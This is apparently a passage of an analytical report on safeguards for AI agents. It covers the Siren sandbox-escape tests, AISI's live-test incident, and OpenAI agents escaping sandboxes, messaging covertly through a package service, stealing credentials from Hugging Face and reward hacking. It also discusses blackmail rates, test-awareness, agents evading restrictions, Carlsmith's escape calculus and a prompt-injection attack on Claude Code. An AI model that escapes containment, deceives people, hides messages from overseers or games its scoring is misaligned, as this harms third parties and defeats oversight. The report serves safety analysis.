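The safety requirements in ToolEmu's prompt were general, and the evidence is mixed on whether rules against specific actions work better. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email and gave some of them a reason to blackmail an executive. AlgeriaTech reports that explicit prohibitions lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, but its corporate espionage rate only from 96% to 75%. *Agentic Misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to reach their goals, so the rates show how well rules work under unusual pressure.

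More recent models have followed rules much better in a different test. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate security flaws. Something useful for the task, such as a password or a file, lay outside each sandbox. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the test used more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, and the agents couldn't finish some tasks from inside. Some prompts stressed urgency or told the agent to search thoroughly, but none gave it permission to leave. A second, sealed sandbox surrounded the first, so an agent that got out couldn't cause real damage.

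The four most recent models looked or tried to get outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6%, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Of two earlier models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7% and Mythos 5 in 25.8%.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions. The rules included not reading files on the host machine, not using passwords unrelated to the task, and stopping to report any missing access. This reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the remaining rate was about 2% or less for the recent models. But Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

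| Test | Behaviour measured | Without the added rules | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu, GPT-4 | Flagged safety failure | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail | 96% | 37% |
| *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 | Corporate espionage | 96% | 75% |
| Siren, four recent Claude models | Looking or reaching outside the sandbox | 21–32% | About 2% or less |

The rows measure different behaviour, so they don't show that rules became more effective over time. Siren's rules covered almost exactly the behaviour that the test measured. In ordinary use, someone has to foresee the problem before writing a rule against it. Besides giving rules, Siren's instructions described the sandbox, so some of the improvement may have come from the models learning where the boundary was.

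Siren's results still support giving agents clear rules, which requires no new training and very little computation. In the recent models, the rules made a common behaviour rare. But with the same six rules, Mythos 5 still failed more often than any administrator would accept from a firewall.

Giving the model a way to report a flaw in the sandbox also reduced attempts to reach outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. Like the option to ask the user in Codex, this gave the agent something acceptable to do when it couldn't finish the task. When the researchers combined the rules, the reporting tools and a filter on commands, five of the six models completely stopped misusing what was outside the sandbox, and the sixth, Mythos 5, still misused it in 0.1% of scenarios, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*.

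Rules can affect an agent's performance as well as its safety, and not always because of what they tell it to do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules improved coding agents' performance as much as expert-selected rules did. The only rules that helped individually were prohibitions. The study measured how well agents completed tasks, so it doesn't show that prohibitions make agents safer, but it suggests that developers should test their rules before relying on them.

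### What these tests show about each safeguard

Emulated tests are a good way to evaluate reward shaping. Developers can run an agent through the same scenarios before and after changing its training reward to see whether the change affected its behaviour in them. They can also test an output filter by placing it between the agent and the emulator and counting the dangerous calls it blocks.

Such tests are less informative about whitelists. They can reveal that an agent misuses an action on the list, for example by deleting the wrong files with a permitted tool, but they can't show whether the software enforces the list. If the coding agent tries to contact an unlisted address, the emulator writes a plausible refusal message, whether or not the real proxy would refuse the connection. To check enforcement, developers have to test the real proxy, as Liu and colleagues did by having their sandboxes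 try to contact forbidden addresses at startup.

The emulator can also get a tool wrong. It might report that a file still exists after the agent has deleted it, or let a command succeed when it would fail on a real computer. Human judges did not consider 31% of the flagged failures realistic, so such errors, together with grading errors, are common enough to affect a score. Developers can handle false alarms by reproducing the serious failures with real tools. Failures that don't appear in the emulator are harder to deal with because nobody knows to look for them.

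In ToolEmu, GPT-4 emulated the tools and graded the runs, and it was also one of the agents. If it fails to predict that a command erases a project's history, it may run the command as the agent, report no damage as the emulator and find nothing wrong as the grader. Agreement between the three roles would then be no evidence that the run was safe. Using different models reduces this risk, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. UnderspecBench avoids the problem by checking the resulting state with ordinary code, but someone has to specify the correct outcome for every task, and the checker may mark a reasonable alternative as wrong.

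No benchmark covers every situation. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) points out that researchers have no systematic way to list all possible unsafe interactions, so they can't tell how many of them a benchmark covers. *AURA-Eval* (2026) adds that the same request can be reasonable in one context and unsafe in another, while many benchmarks test fixed scenarios. An agent may pass such a benchmark because it avoids a command everywhere, even where the command is harmless and useful.

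A perfect score doesn't rule out failures, even in situations that resemble the test. An agent that fails on 2% of similar tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 144 independent cases. A developer who sees no failures in 144 cases can therefore rule out failure rates much above 2%, but not a rate of 1%. At 1%, an agent that handles 1,000 such tasks a day would fail about ten times. Test failures are more conclusive, because a single realistic one shows that a safeguard doesn't always work.

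### Agents that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which may not be true if the agent can tell the two apart. The Decoder reports on a study by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and Apollo Research, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at distinguishing tests from real tasks in situations where a model acts as an agent.

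A sandbox may not hide the difference either. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes one of its experiments in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* An agent inside one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though the institute had taken measures to prevent this.

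In Siren, the four recent models raised the possibility of a test in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. O'Rahilly and Kaviani couldn't tell whether the recent models behaved better because they suspected a test or because their training had taught them both caution and suspicion.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves at rate r otherwise. If it suspects a test in a share s of scenarios, the measured rate is

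(1 − s) × r

With s = 0.67, a measured rate of 1% means that r is about 3%. Even the highest rate among the recent models, 1.6%, would put r below 5%, far below the 25.8% measured for Mythos 5, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The calculation would fail if the models often recognised a test without mentioning it, and researchers can't easily check that.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In a review of its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic found that an older model had carried on after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet, while its latest model stopped. Training a model to behave well only when it believes the consequences are real would be dangerous, because it may wrongly believe they are not.

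### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Live testing avoids the emulator's errors by letting the agent use real systems, but then its mistakes can affect real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The institute had seven models try to break into simulated computer networks, for example to find a protected piece of data, and ran the test 122 times. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems, with open internet access so they could download tools. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities.

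Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm outside the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
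|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and they don't show that Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in a fifth of its tasks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents acted the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed. The institute doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

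The live test exposed cooperation between runs, which its designers hadn't planned to study. An emulated test would probably have missed it. In ToolEmu, the emulator creates a new world for each run, so an agent can't leave anything behind for the next one.

The incident is also informative about safeguards, mainly because so few were in place. The classifiers were off, so it doesn't show how well they would have worked. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company added explicit boundaries to its prompts after incidents in its own evaluations. Siren's results suggest that this would help but might not have been enough for Mythos 5.

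A network whitelist would have been a firmer limit. The agents didn't try to break out of their virtual machines, and didn't need to, because they already had internet access. The institute used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this one. But much of the activity took place on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and a whitelist meant for downloading tools might well include it. The whitelist would have had to allow downloads from GitHub but block posts and messages.

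The institute's monitoring was not designed to follow the evaluation in real time. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, the outcome had depended on whether members of the public recognised malicious code.

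## Whether behavioural safeguards alone are enough for capable agents

AISI's test left open whether behavioural safeguards would have prevented the harm. A more general argument concludes that such safeguards are not enough for capable agents. It has four premises:

1. Training and filtering lower the rate of harmful actions but don't bring it to zero.
2. A more capable agent finds more routes to its goal that nobody thought to forbid.
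3. A more capable agent acts more often and with wider access, so the same rate of harmful actions produces more harms and larger ones.
4. Some harms can't be undone.

An agent that could cause irreversible harm needs some limit that holds even if the agent misbehaves and the model that checks it makes a mistake. Agents that can't cause such harm don't need this limit. For example, good training may be enough for an agent that builds playlists on a music service, because it can't do much lasting damage.

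### Better models make fewer errors

Recent models behave better than older ones. In the Siren test, the four most recent Claude models misused what was outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. If developers keep reducing the rate of misuse this quickly, it might soon be too low to matter.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how many tasks the agents handle. A rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for an agent that handles a few tasks a day, but a service that handles a million would still have 100 failures daily.

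Developers would also find it hard to confirm a very low failure rate. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, they would need about three million independent tests without a failure, in situations similar to those the agent will encounter in use.

People make mistakes too, and no employer expects perfection. But employers don't rely on good behaviour alone. A bank that trusts its staff may still require a second signature on large transfers.

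### Filters improve along with agents

A more capable agent finds more routes around safeguards, but developers can also build their filters from more capable models. Anthropic has already reduced the miss rate of Claude Code's filter without changing the agent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that a filter only has to recognise harmful behaviour while it is happening, whereas people who secure an environment in advance have to think of every route the agent might take.

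Whether filters keep up with agents depends on how fast each improves. Suppose an agent can find ten ways to cause harm and the filter misses 20% of them, which leaves two unblocked. If the next agent finds 40 ways and the next filter misses 10%, four are unblocked, even though the filter's miss rate has halved. The miss rate would have to fall to 5% to keep the number at two.

Safeguards may also improve later than agents do. A classifier trained on past misconduct is least reliable against a method an agent has just discovered, and developers can add that method to the training examples only after someone notices it.

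The same premise is a problem for environmental controls, because an agent that finds unexpected ways past a filter may also find unexpected ways out of a sandbox. The argument shows that behavioural safeguards aren't enough on their own, but it doesn't follow that any particular sandbox will contain the agent.

### Access is a choice

Developers could keep a more capable agent in the same restricted sandbox as the previous model, and a lower error rate would then mean less harm.

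This is true, but it supports the conclusion, because a restriction the agent can't remove is an environmental control. The objection would weaken the conclusion only if asking the agent not to use its access were enough to contain it.

Developers also have reasons to widen access, since an agent can't work on a system it can't reach. In a technical report on its July 2026 incident, OpenAI explains that some research tasks needed web browsing or software packages, so its sandboxes could provide them. An agent may also gain access nobody chose to give it, for instance by finding a password published by mistake.

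### When a falling error rate outpaces growing use

The total harm in a year is the number of actions, times the share that are harmful, times the average damage each harmful action does:

H = N × r × L

If N grows by a factor of g each year, L grows by a factor of k, and r falls by a factor of s, total harm changes by a factor of gk/s each year. It therefore falls only if s is greater than gk. The table starts from 100 units of harm, with use assumed to triple every year.

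| Error rate each year | Average damage each year | Total harm each year | Total after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a half | Unchanged | × 1.5 | 506 |
| Falls to a quarter | Unchanged | × 0.75 | 32 |
| Falls to a quarter | Doubles | × 1.5 | 506 |
| Falls to an eighth | Doubles | × 0.75 | 32 |

In the first row, total harm grows fivefold even though the error rate halves every year. In the third row, the error rate falls twice as fast, but wider access doubles the average damage and cancels the gain. These growth rates are only illustrations, and nobody has published reliable figures for all three factors.

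A fall in the number of harmful actions is less reassuring when a single failure would be unacceptable than when the harms are small and repairable. Suppose there are 100 harmful actions in the first year and one in 1,000 is irreversible. The expected number of irreversible harms that year is 0.1. If the number of harmful actions then falls by a quarter every year, the expected total over all years, including the first, is 0.1/(1 − 0.75) = 0.4. Treating the harms as independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If the number of harmful actions instead grows by half every year, the chance is about 73% after five years.

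The falling error rate therefore makes a large difference, but whether a one-in-three chance of irreversible harm is acceptable still depends on what the harm is.

### Most deployments can be reversed

Developers can restore a deleted file from a backup, undo a change to a repository or withdraw a faulty release. Caper automatically undoes commands that its judging model rejects. If people could reverse everything an agent did, its errors would only waste time and money.

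But a reversal works only if the backup is intact, and in the PocketOS incident the agent reportedly deleted the backups along with the database. Someone also has to notice the problem in time, and the effects have to stay within systems that the developers control. For example, a company can't undo the leak of a document that outsiders have already read, though it can replace a leaked password.

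The objection does show that firm limits needn't cover everything. A developer could let the coding agent freely edit its own copy of the repository and reserve the strictest limits for publishing code, sending data out and using passwords.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to develop a working attack. A successful attack reveals a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which the agent submits as its answer. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

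The agents were trying to do well on the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which concludes from recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agent aimed to steal the solutions instead of solving the tasks.

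METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, reached a somewhat different conclusion. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had already found a way to produce the flag for any task. The agents had identified a risk that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could trick it. This account is probably more accurate, because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their commands.

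The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had read online about a stricter scoring program, but OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents were reward hacking, but they were wrong about how they would be scored.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that put more effort into reasoning were more likely to join these discussions. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which is a sensible use of training.

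### The permitted channel that failed

The sandboxes had no direct internet access. OpenAI let agents install software through an internal package service, which could download packages from the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to send requests of their own.

On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service, which was an exception to the general rule against outside connections. Claude Cowork's whitelist had the same weakness, though in OpenAI's case the agents also had to break the permitted service.

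The package service also gave the agents a way to communicate. In May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving notes in it for one another. They didn't need a software flaw to do this at first, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write files there. After the agents' activity caused the service to fail in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents were leaving messages in folder names.

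OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but within about a day the agents found another that nobody had thought to forbid.

METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They divided up the work and shared what they found, so hundreds of agents could use what one discovered.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets.

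The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors.

### What the incident shows about filters and environments

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the product versions' instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. OpenAI adds that its monitors for the models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

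The incident is therefore only weak evidence that filters fail. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the missing safeguards would have helped considerably. The models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions OpenAI uses in its products. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. The current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

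These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own safeguards and calls some of the experiments preliminary. It had also improved the monitors specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so they would probably do less well on misconduct that nobody had studied yet.

A hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack either. If it had applied to the 700 agents that took part, about seven would still have joined. They would have had fewer discoveries to share, but a single agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and posted them for the others.

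The agents' own restraint also varied. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another paused when it recognised that its task didn't cover real systems, but a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Good behaviour by most of a group may therefore not be enough if the agents can influence one another.

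Training may have made the agents' behaviour worse. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and some earned rewards for getting past obstacles in unintended ways. OpenAI says such rewards can reinforce the behaviour. The attack is a reason to be wary of training on flawed tasks, but it doesn't show that better training would have failed.

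The incident is much stronger evidence that an environment can fail. OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox, and the agents still got out. A single case is enough to show that this can happen, though not how often.

Some environmental limits did hold. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's account of the company's timeline, reports that two attempts to enter Hugging Face's main production database failed because the database accepted connections only from approved network addresses. The agent did get into another internal database, using a password it had found in a service's settings.

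The comparison suggests that a network allowlist can protect a database even after an attacker has stolen passwords. But the evidence is a second-hand account of two attempts, and the agent might have succeeded if it had taken over a machine with an approved address.

### How late people noticed

Both companies had signs of trouble that they didn't act on soon enough. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but they decided to let it continue. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

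Hugging Face's system also detected the intrusion but didn't mark the alert as critical, so nobody paged the on-call team immediately. A reasoning monitor that had alerted OpenAI a day before the breach would have helped only if staff had understood the alert and stopped the run.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This is clearly better than leaving the decision open, but hundreds of agents working together can do a lot in 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut the agents down automatically.

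The delay matters for the claim that people can reverse most mistakes. Hugging Face was able to repair much of the damage by replacing its credentials and rebuilding some of its systems, but it could not undo the copying of its private code. If the agents had tried to destroy or publish data, they would have had days to do so.

More attempts also make it more likely that an agent will get past a safeguard. Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, but if each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of opening a useful route, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. This applies to environmental limits as much as to filters, because thousands of attempts may defeat a sandbox that would withstand one.

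### The view that these were ordinary misconfigurations

Some commentators, including Jane McCallion in ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, think the incidents were mainly failures of ordinary computer security. McCallion argues that the agents had no will of their own and did what people had directed them to do. She advises businesses to set an agent's limits correctly, check them regularly and monitor the agent in use.

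This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents well. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. According to ITPro, a miscommunication had given Anthropic's models internet access on three occasions, so they didn't need an elaborate escape.

It fits OpenAI's incident less well. McCallion suggests that the agents' notes may have been routine updates to an instruction file, but OpenAI found that agents had left them in a package service that was never meant for communication. Checking the settings also wouldn't necessarily have revealed the unknown flaws in that service. She has a stronger point when she asks why OpenAI hadn't completely cut off such a capable model from outside networks.

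SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues the same view more persuasively. It recommends familiar measures, such as isolating anything that runs code, limiting each program's access and replacing credentials often. It describes the attacker's speed and its ability to work without human direction as new. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East likewise notes that the types of weakness were all familiar and that a skilled person might have found the same route.

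This view is compatible with the four-premise argument. If competent companies misconfigure their systems, agents will sometimes have access that nobody intended, regardless of policy. But a misconfigured network does no damage until an agent misuses it. Once an environment has failed, the agent's behaviour can determine whether anyone gets hurt, as the contrast between Anthropic's older and latest models on the real internet suggests.

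Calling an incident a misconfiguration also doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that was also an escaped experiment.

### Controllability as a separate goal

Others conclude that developers need to make agents both well behaved and controllable. An agent might behave well on average and still ignore an order to stop. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) defines controllability as whether people can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict an agent while it is running, without making it less useful the rest of the time.

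They list five requirements. A control signal must take priority over the agent's task and be able to stop a harmful course of action in time. The software must enforce the signal rather than just encourage the agent to follow it. The restriction must stay in force as the agent continues working, and people must be able to inspect the decisions afterwards.

The ControlBench benchmark has 900 tasks in six categories, such as gathering information about internal systems or bypassing a company's rules. Each task gives the agent an objective, a restriction and something it must not do. A run counts as a failure if the agent continues towards the forbidden result.

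Li and colleagues tested an agent that combined the OpenClaw software with the model GPT-5.2, and it failed on 63% of the tasks. They then added safety "skills", which are packages that users can install to guide an agent's behaviour. One set of skills reduced the failure rate to 58%, and a system that selected skills automatically reduced it to 59%. The rate stayed at 90% or above in the tasks about gathering internal information. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same result.

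With 900 tasks, chance could shift each overall rate by about three percentage points, so even this small improvement is uncertain. The researchers wrote the tasks using techniques for getting models to misbehave, so the rates don't predict how often agents would disobey in ordinary work. Some failures consist of helping with a harmful request rather than ignoring an order to stop, so the benchmark partly tests refusals.

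The experiment supports the claim that added guidance may do little for an agent under pressure. As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose a control layer between the agent and its tools, so that the agent can't execute any action directly, but none of the versions they tested had one. They acknowledge that a complete technical solution may not exist yet.

### Carlsmith on restricting an agent's options

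In Carlsmith's framework, an AI "goes rogue" when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative option. People who don't fully trust an AI's motives can try to remove its rogue options, make them less likely to succeed, or make cooperation more attractive.

Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, a failed one at −10 and cooperation at 20. If p is the chance of success, attempting to escape is worth

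100p − 10(1 − p) = 110p − 10

Attempting to escape is worth more to the AI than cooperating, which is worth 20, if the chance of success, p, is above about 27%. With p at 40%, the attempt is worth 34 and the AI tries it. If better security lowers p to 20%, the attempt is worth 12 and the AI cooperates. Security can therefore change the AI's decision without making escape impossible, which is why Carlsmith thinks even partly successful security is valuable.

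Making cooperation worth 40 would also have worked with p at 40%. Carlsmith suggests offering AIs things that would be useful for many different goals, such as limited control over some computing power. He is wary, for moral and practical reasons, of threatening an AI with a worse outcome if it fails. The calculation assumes that the AI weighs its options consistently, and the agents in the July incident often didn't. Some abandoned their own tasks and worked for the group.

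Carlsmith divides ways of restricting an AI's options into limiting its capabilities and securing its environment. Securing the environment includes checking the AI's actions while it works, withholding tools and information, giving parts of the task to weaker models, and protecting the software it runs on. He also recommends making the wider world harder to attack, for example through better cybersecurity, because an AI might escape its immediate environment.

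Developers may not be able to afford a careful review of every action. If they check a random 10% of actions and an AI needs five actions to cause serious harm, the chance that they check none of the five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Checks can also come too late if the AI completes all five before anyone responds. Carlsmith expects cheaper and faster automated review to ease both problems, so he doesn't consider them fundamental.

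He is more worried about what he calls superhuman strategies. These are plans for gaining power that people couldn't have thought of beforehand, or couldn't recognise as dangerous while an AI was carrying them out. People can't secure the environment in advance against a plan they can't think of, and watching the AI won't help if they also can't recognise the plan as dangerous.

The July incident was an example of the first problem but not the second. OpenAI hadn't foreseen the messages in the package service or the flaws that gave the agents access to the internet. But its staff noticed the messages and the forbidden connections weeks before the attack. They could still understand what the agents were doing, though not how serious it was.

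Carlsmith considers restricting options most promising for an AI of roughly human ability, which might be useful enough to help with safety research and still limited enough for people to contain. It could help people build better safeguards for the next system. He cautions that such an AI may be far better than people at some tasks, including ones that help it avoid detection.

Developers can test an environment by having people or models try to break out of it. Carlsmith points out that this test is informative only if the attackers try hard and are about as capable as the AI that developers want to contain. Even then, they may miss a route that the AI would find. OpenAI had tested its sandbox too, and now plans to have its own models attack its defences regularly. This should find more flaws than occasional checks, provided the models report what they find.

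For superintelligent agents, Carlsmith is much less hopeful. He thinks securing an environment against such an agent would require superhuman ability, so people would need help from other AIs. The approach might succeed if people could trust those AIs not to work against them. Otherwise, the AIs might leave flaws in the defences or approve harmful actions, and people would have no reliable way to tell.

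He also notes that developers can't solve this by limiting the agent's abilities, since a superintelligent agent is by definition far better than people at every cognitive task. He therefore recommends being very sceptical of any safety plan that depends on closing off such an agent's options. He argues that by the time anyone builds one, people will probably also need a mature science of shaping AIs' motivations.

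## Combining safeguards with limits enforced outside the agent

Most developers both train an agent well and restrict what it can reach. An extra safeguard helps less the more often it fails in the same cases as the others.

### How much each layer adds

Suppose a harmful action takes effect only if three safeguards all miss it, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, the chance that an action gets past all three is

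0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. But suppose 5% of harmful actions defeat all three safeguards for the same reason. The safeguards still miss 0.1% of the other 95%, so the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the shared weakness, so improving the individual safeguards hardly helps:

| Change | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
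| Add a fourth safeguard that also misses 10% | 5.01% |
| Halve each safeguard's own miss rate | 5.01% |
| Halve the share of actions that defeat all of them | 2.6% |

Testing each safeguard separately won't reveal a shared weakness. Suppose each one misses 10% of harmful actions, half because of the shared weakness and half independently of the others. Separate tests would show a 10% miss rate for each, the same as if all their failures were independent, but together they would miss just over 5%. Running all three on the same 100 harmful actions would probably expose the problem, since about five should get through and the chance that none does is below 1%. This works only if the test includes the kind of action that all three miss.

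### Why safeguards fail together

An agent and a judging model from the same family may share blind spots, as could happen in ToolEmu when GPT-4 filled every role. A judge from a different family helps only if it has the information needed to spot the danger. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code's auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive and ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. Nothing in the code mentioned that file, so a judge from another company could easily have missed it too.

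In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Safeguards can therefore interfere with one another, which the calculation above leaves out.

Shared equipment is another common cause. In the Hugging Face incident, each of OpenAI's agents had its own sandbox, but they all used the same package service. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. About one agent would escape on average if their sandboxes were completely separate, but if they share an exit, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds the flaw, and it can then tell all the others.

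A mistaken assumption can also disable several safeguards. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies during cyber evaluations, their prompts had said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the network was open. The misunderstanding behind this removed the network limit and gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. According to Willison, one company became a target because its name matched a fictional one in the test. This affected only six of 141,006 runs, but good intentions did little to prevent harm in those runs.

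Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, also sees a mistaken assumption about intent in OpenAI's incident. In his view, OpenAI relied on a single judgement of the model's intent, made at the start of the test with little context (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). An agent can gain new abilities during a long task, so Alabi recommends reassessing its tools, and whether it should continue, each time it gains one.

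### The three safeguards compared

Reward shaping, filters and whitelists have different weaknesses, which is the main reason to combine them.

| | Reward shaping | Output filter | Action whitelist outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During training | After the agent proposes an action and before it runs | When the agent requests an action or a connection |
| What it depends on | What the model learned, and whether that carries over to new situations | The rules or judging model, and the context they receive | Correct enforcement, and an author who knows what each entry allows |
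| Source of harm it addresses best | The model's own misbehaviour | Recognisable harm from any source | Misuse or hijacking that needs an unlisted tool or address |
| Cost in useful work | None directly at run time, though heavy penalties can make an agent decline tasks | False alarms, delay and extra computing | Every useful action that nobody listed |
| How it fails | The agent finds a rewarded route that its designers didn't intend | A harmful action looks ordinary, or the filter lacks context | A listed item allows more than its author intended, or the agent gets around the enforcement |
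| Whether people can see the failure | Often not, because successful cheating looks like success | False alarms are obvious, but misses are silent | A missing entry soon causes a complaint, but misuse of a listed one looks like authorised activity |

All three safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic points out that after planted instructions have led an agent to leak data, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request. A developer who relies on alerts to judge the safeguards will therefore overestimate how well they work.

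Suppose the developers of the coding agent use all three. They train it with stronger tests and a penalty for editing test files. A judging model checks its shell commands. The operating system lets it write only in the source folder and connect only to a fixed copy of the package index.

| What could go wrong | Training | Filter | Whitelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the tests | Makes it less likely | May catch it | Blocks it |
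| The agent writes code that recognises the test inputs | Makes it less likely | Has little to go on | Permits it |
| The agent wipes the source folder | Makes it less likely | Catches an obvious command | Permits it |
| A package contains malicious code | Has little effect | Has little to go on | Permits installation, but blocks connections to unlisted addresses |
| The agent sends a password to an outsider | Makes it less likely | May catch it | Blocks unlisted addresses |

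The agent faces three layers when it tries to edit the tests, but in practice only one when it writes code that recognises the test inputs. If training misses 10% of those cases, the three layers together still miss nearly 10%. The developers could add a layer by keeping a second set of tests outside the sandbox and running them after the agent finishes. They could also protect the source folder with a backup that the agent can't reach. Both measures are environmental controls and take little effort to set up.

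### What environmental controls add

A network rule doesn't learn from examples, so it is unlikely to share a classifier's blind spots. It can also keep working after an agent has taken over its machine. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, and Anthropic enforces two of them from outside the machine's operating system, so those two should keep working even if the agent gains complete control of that system.

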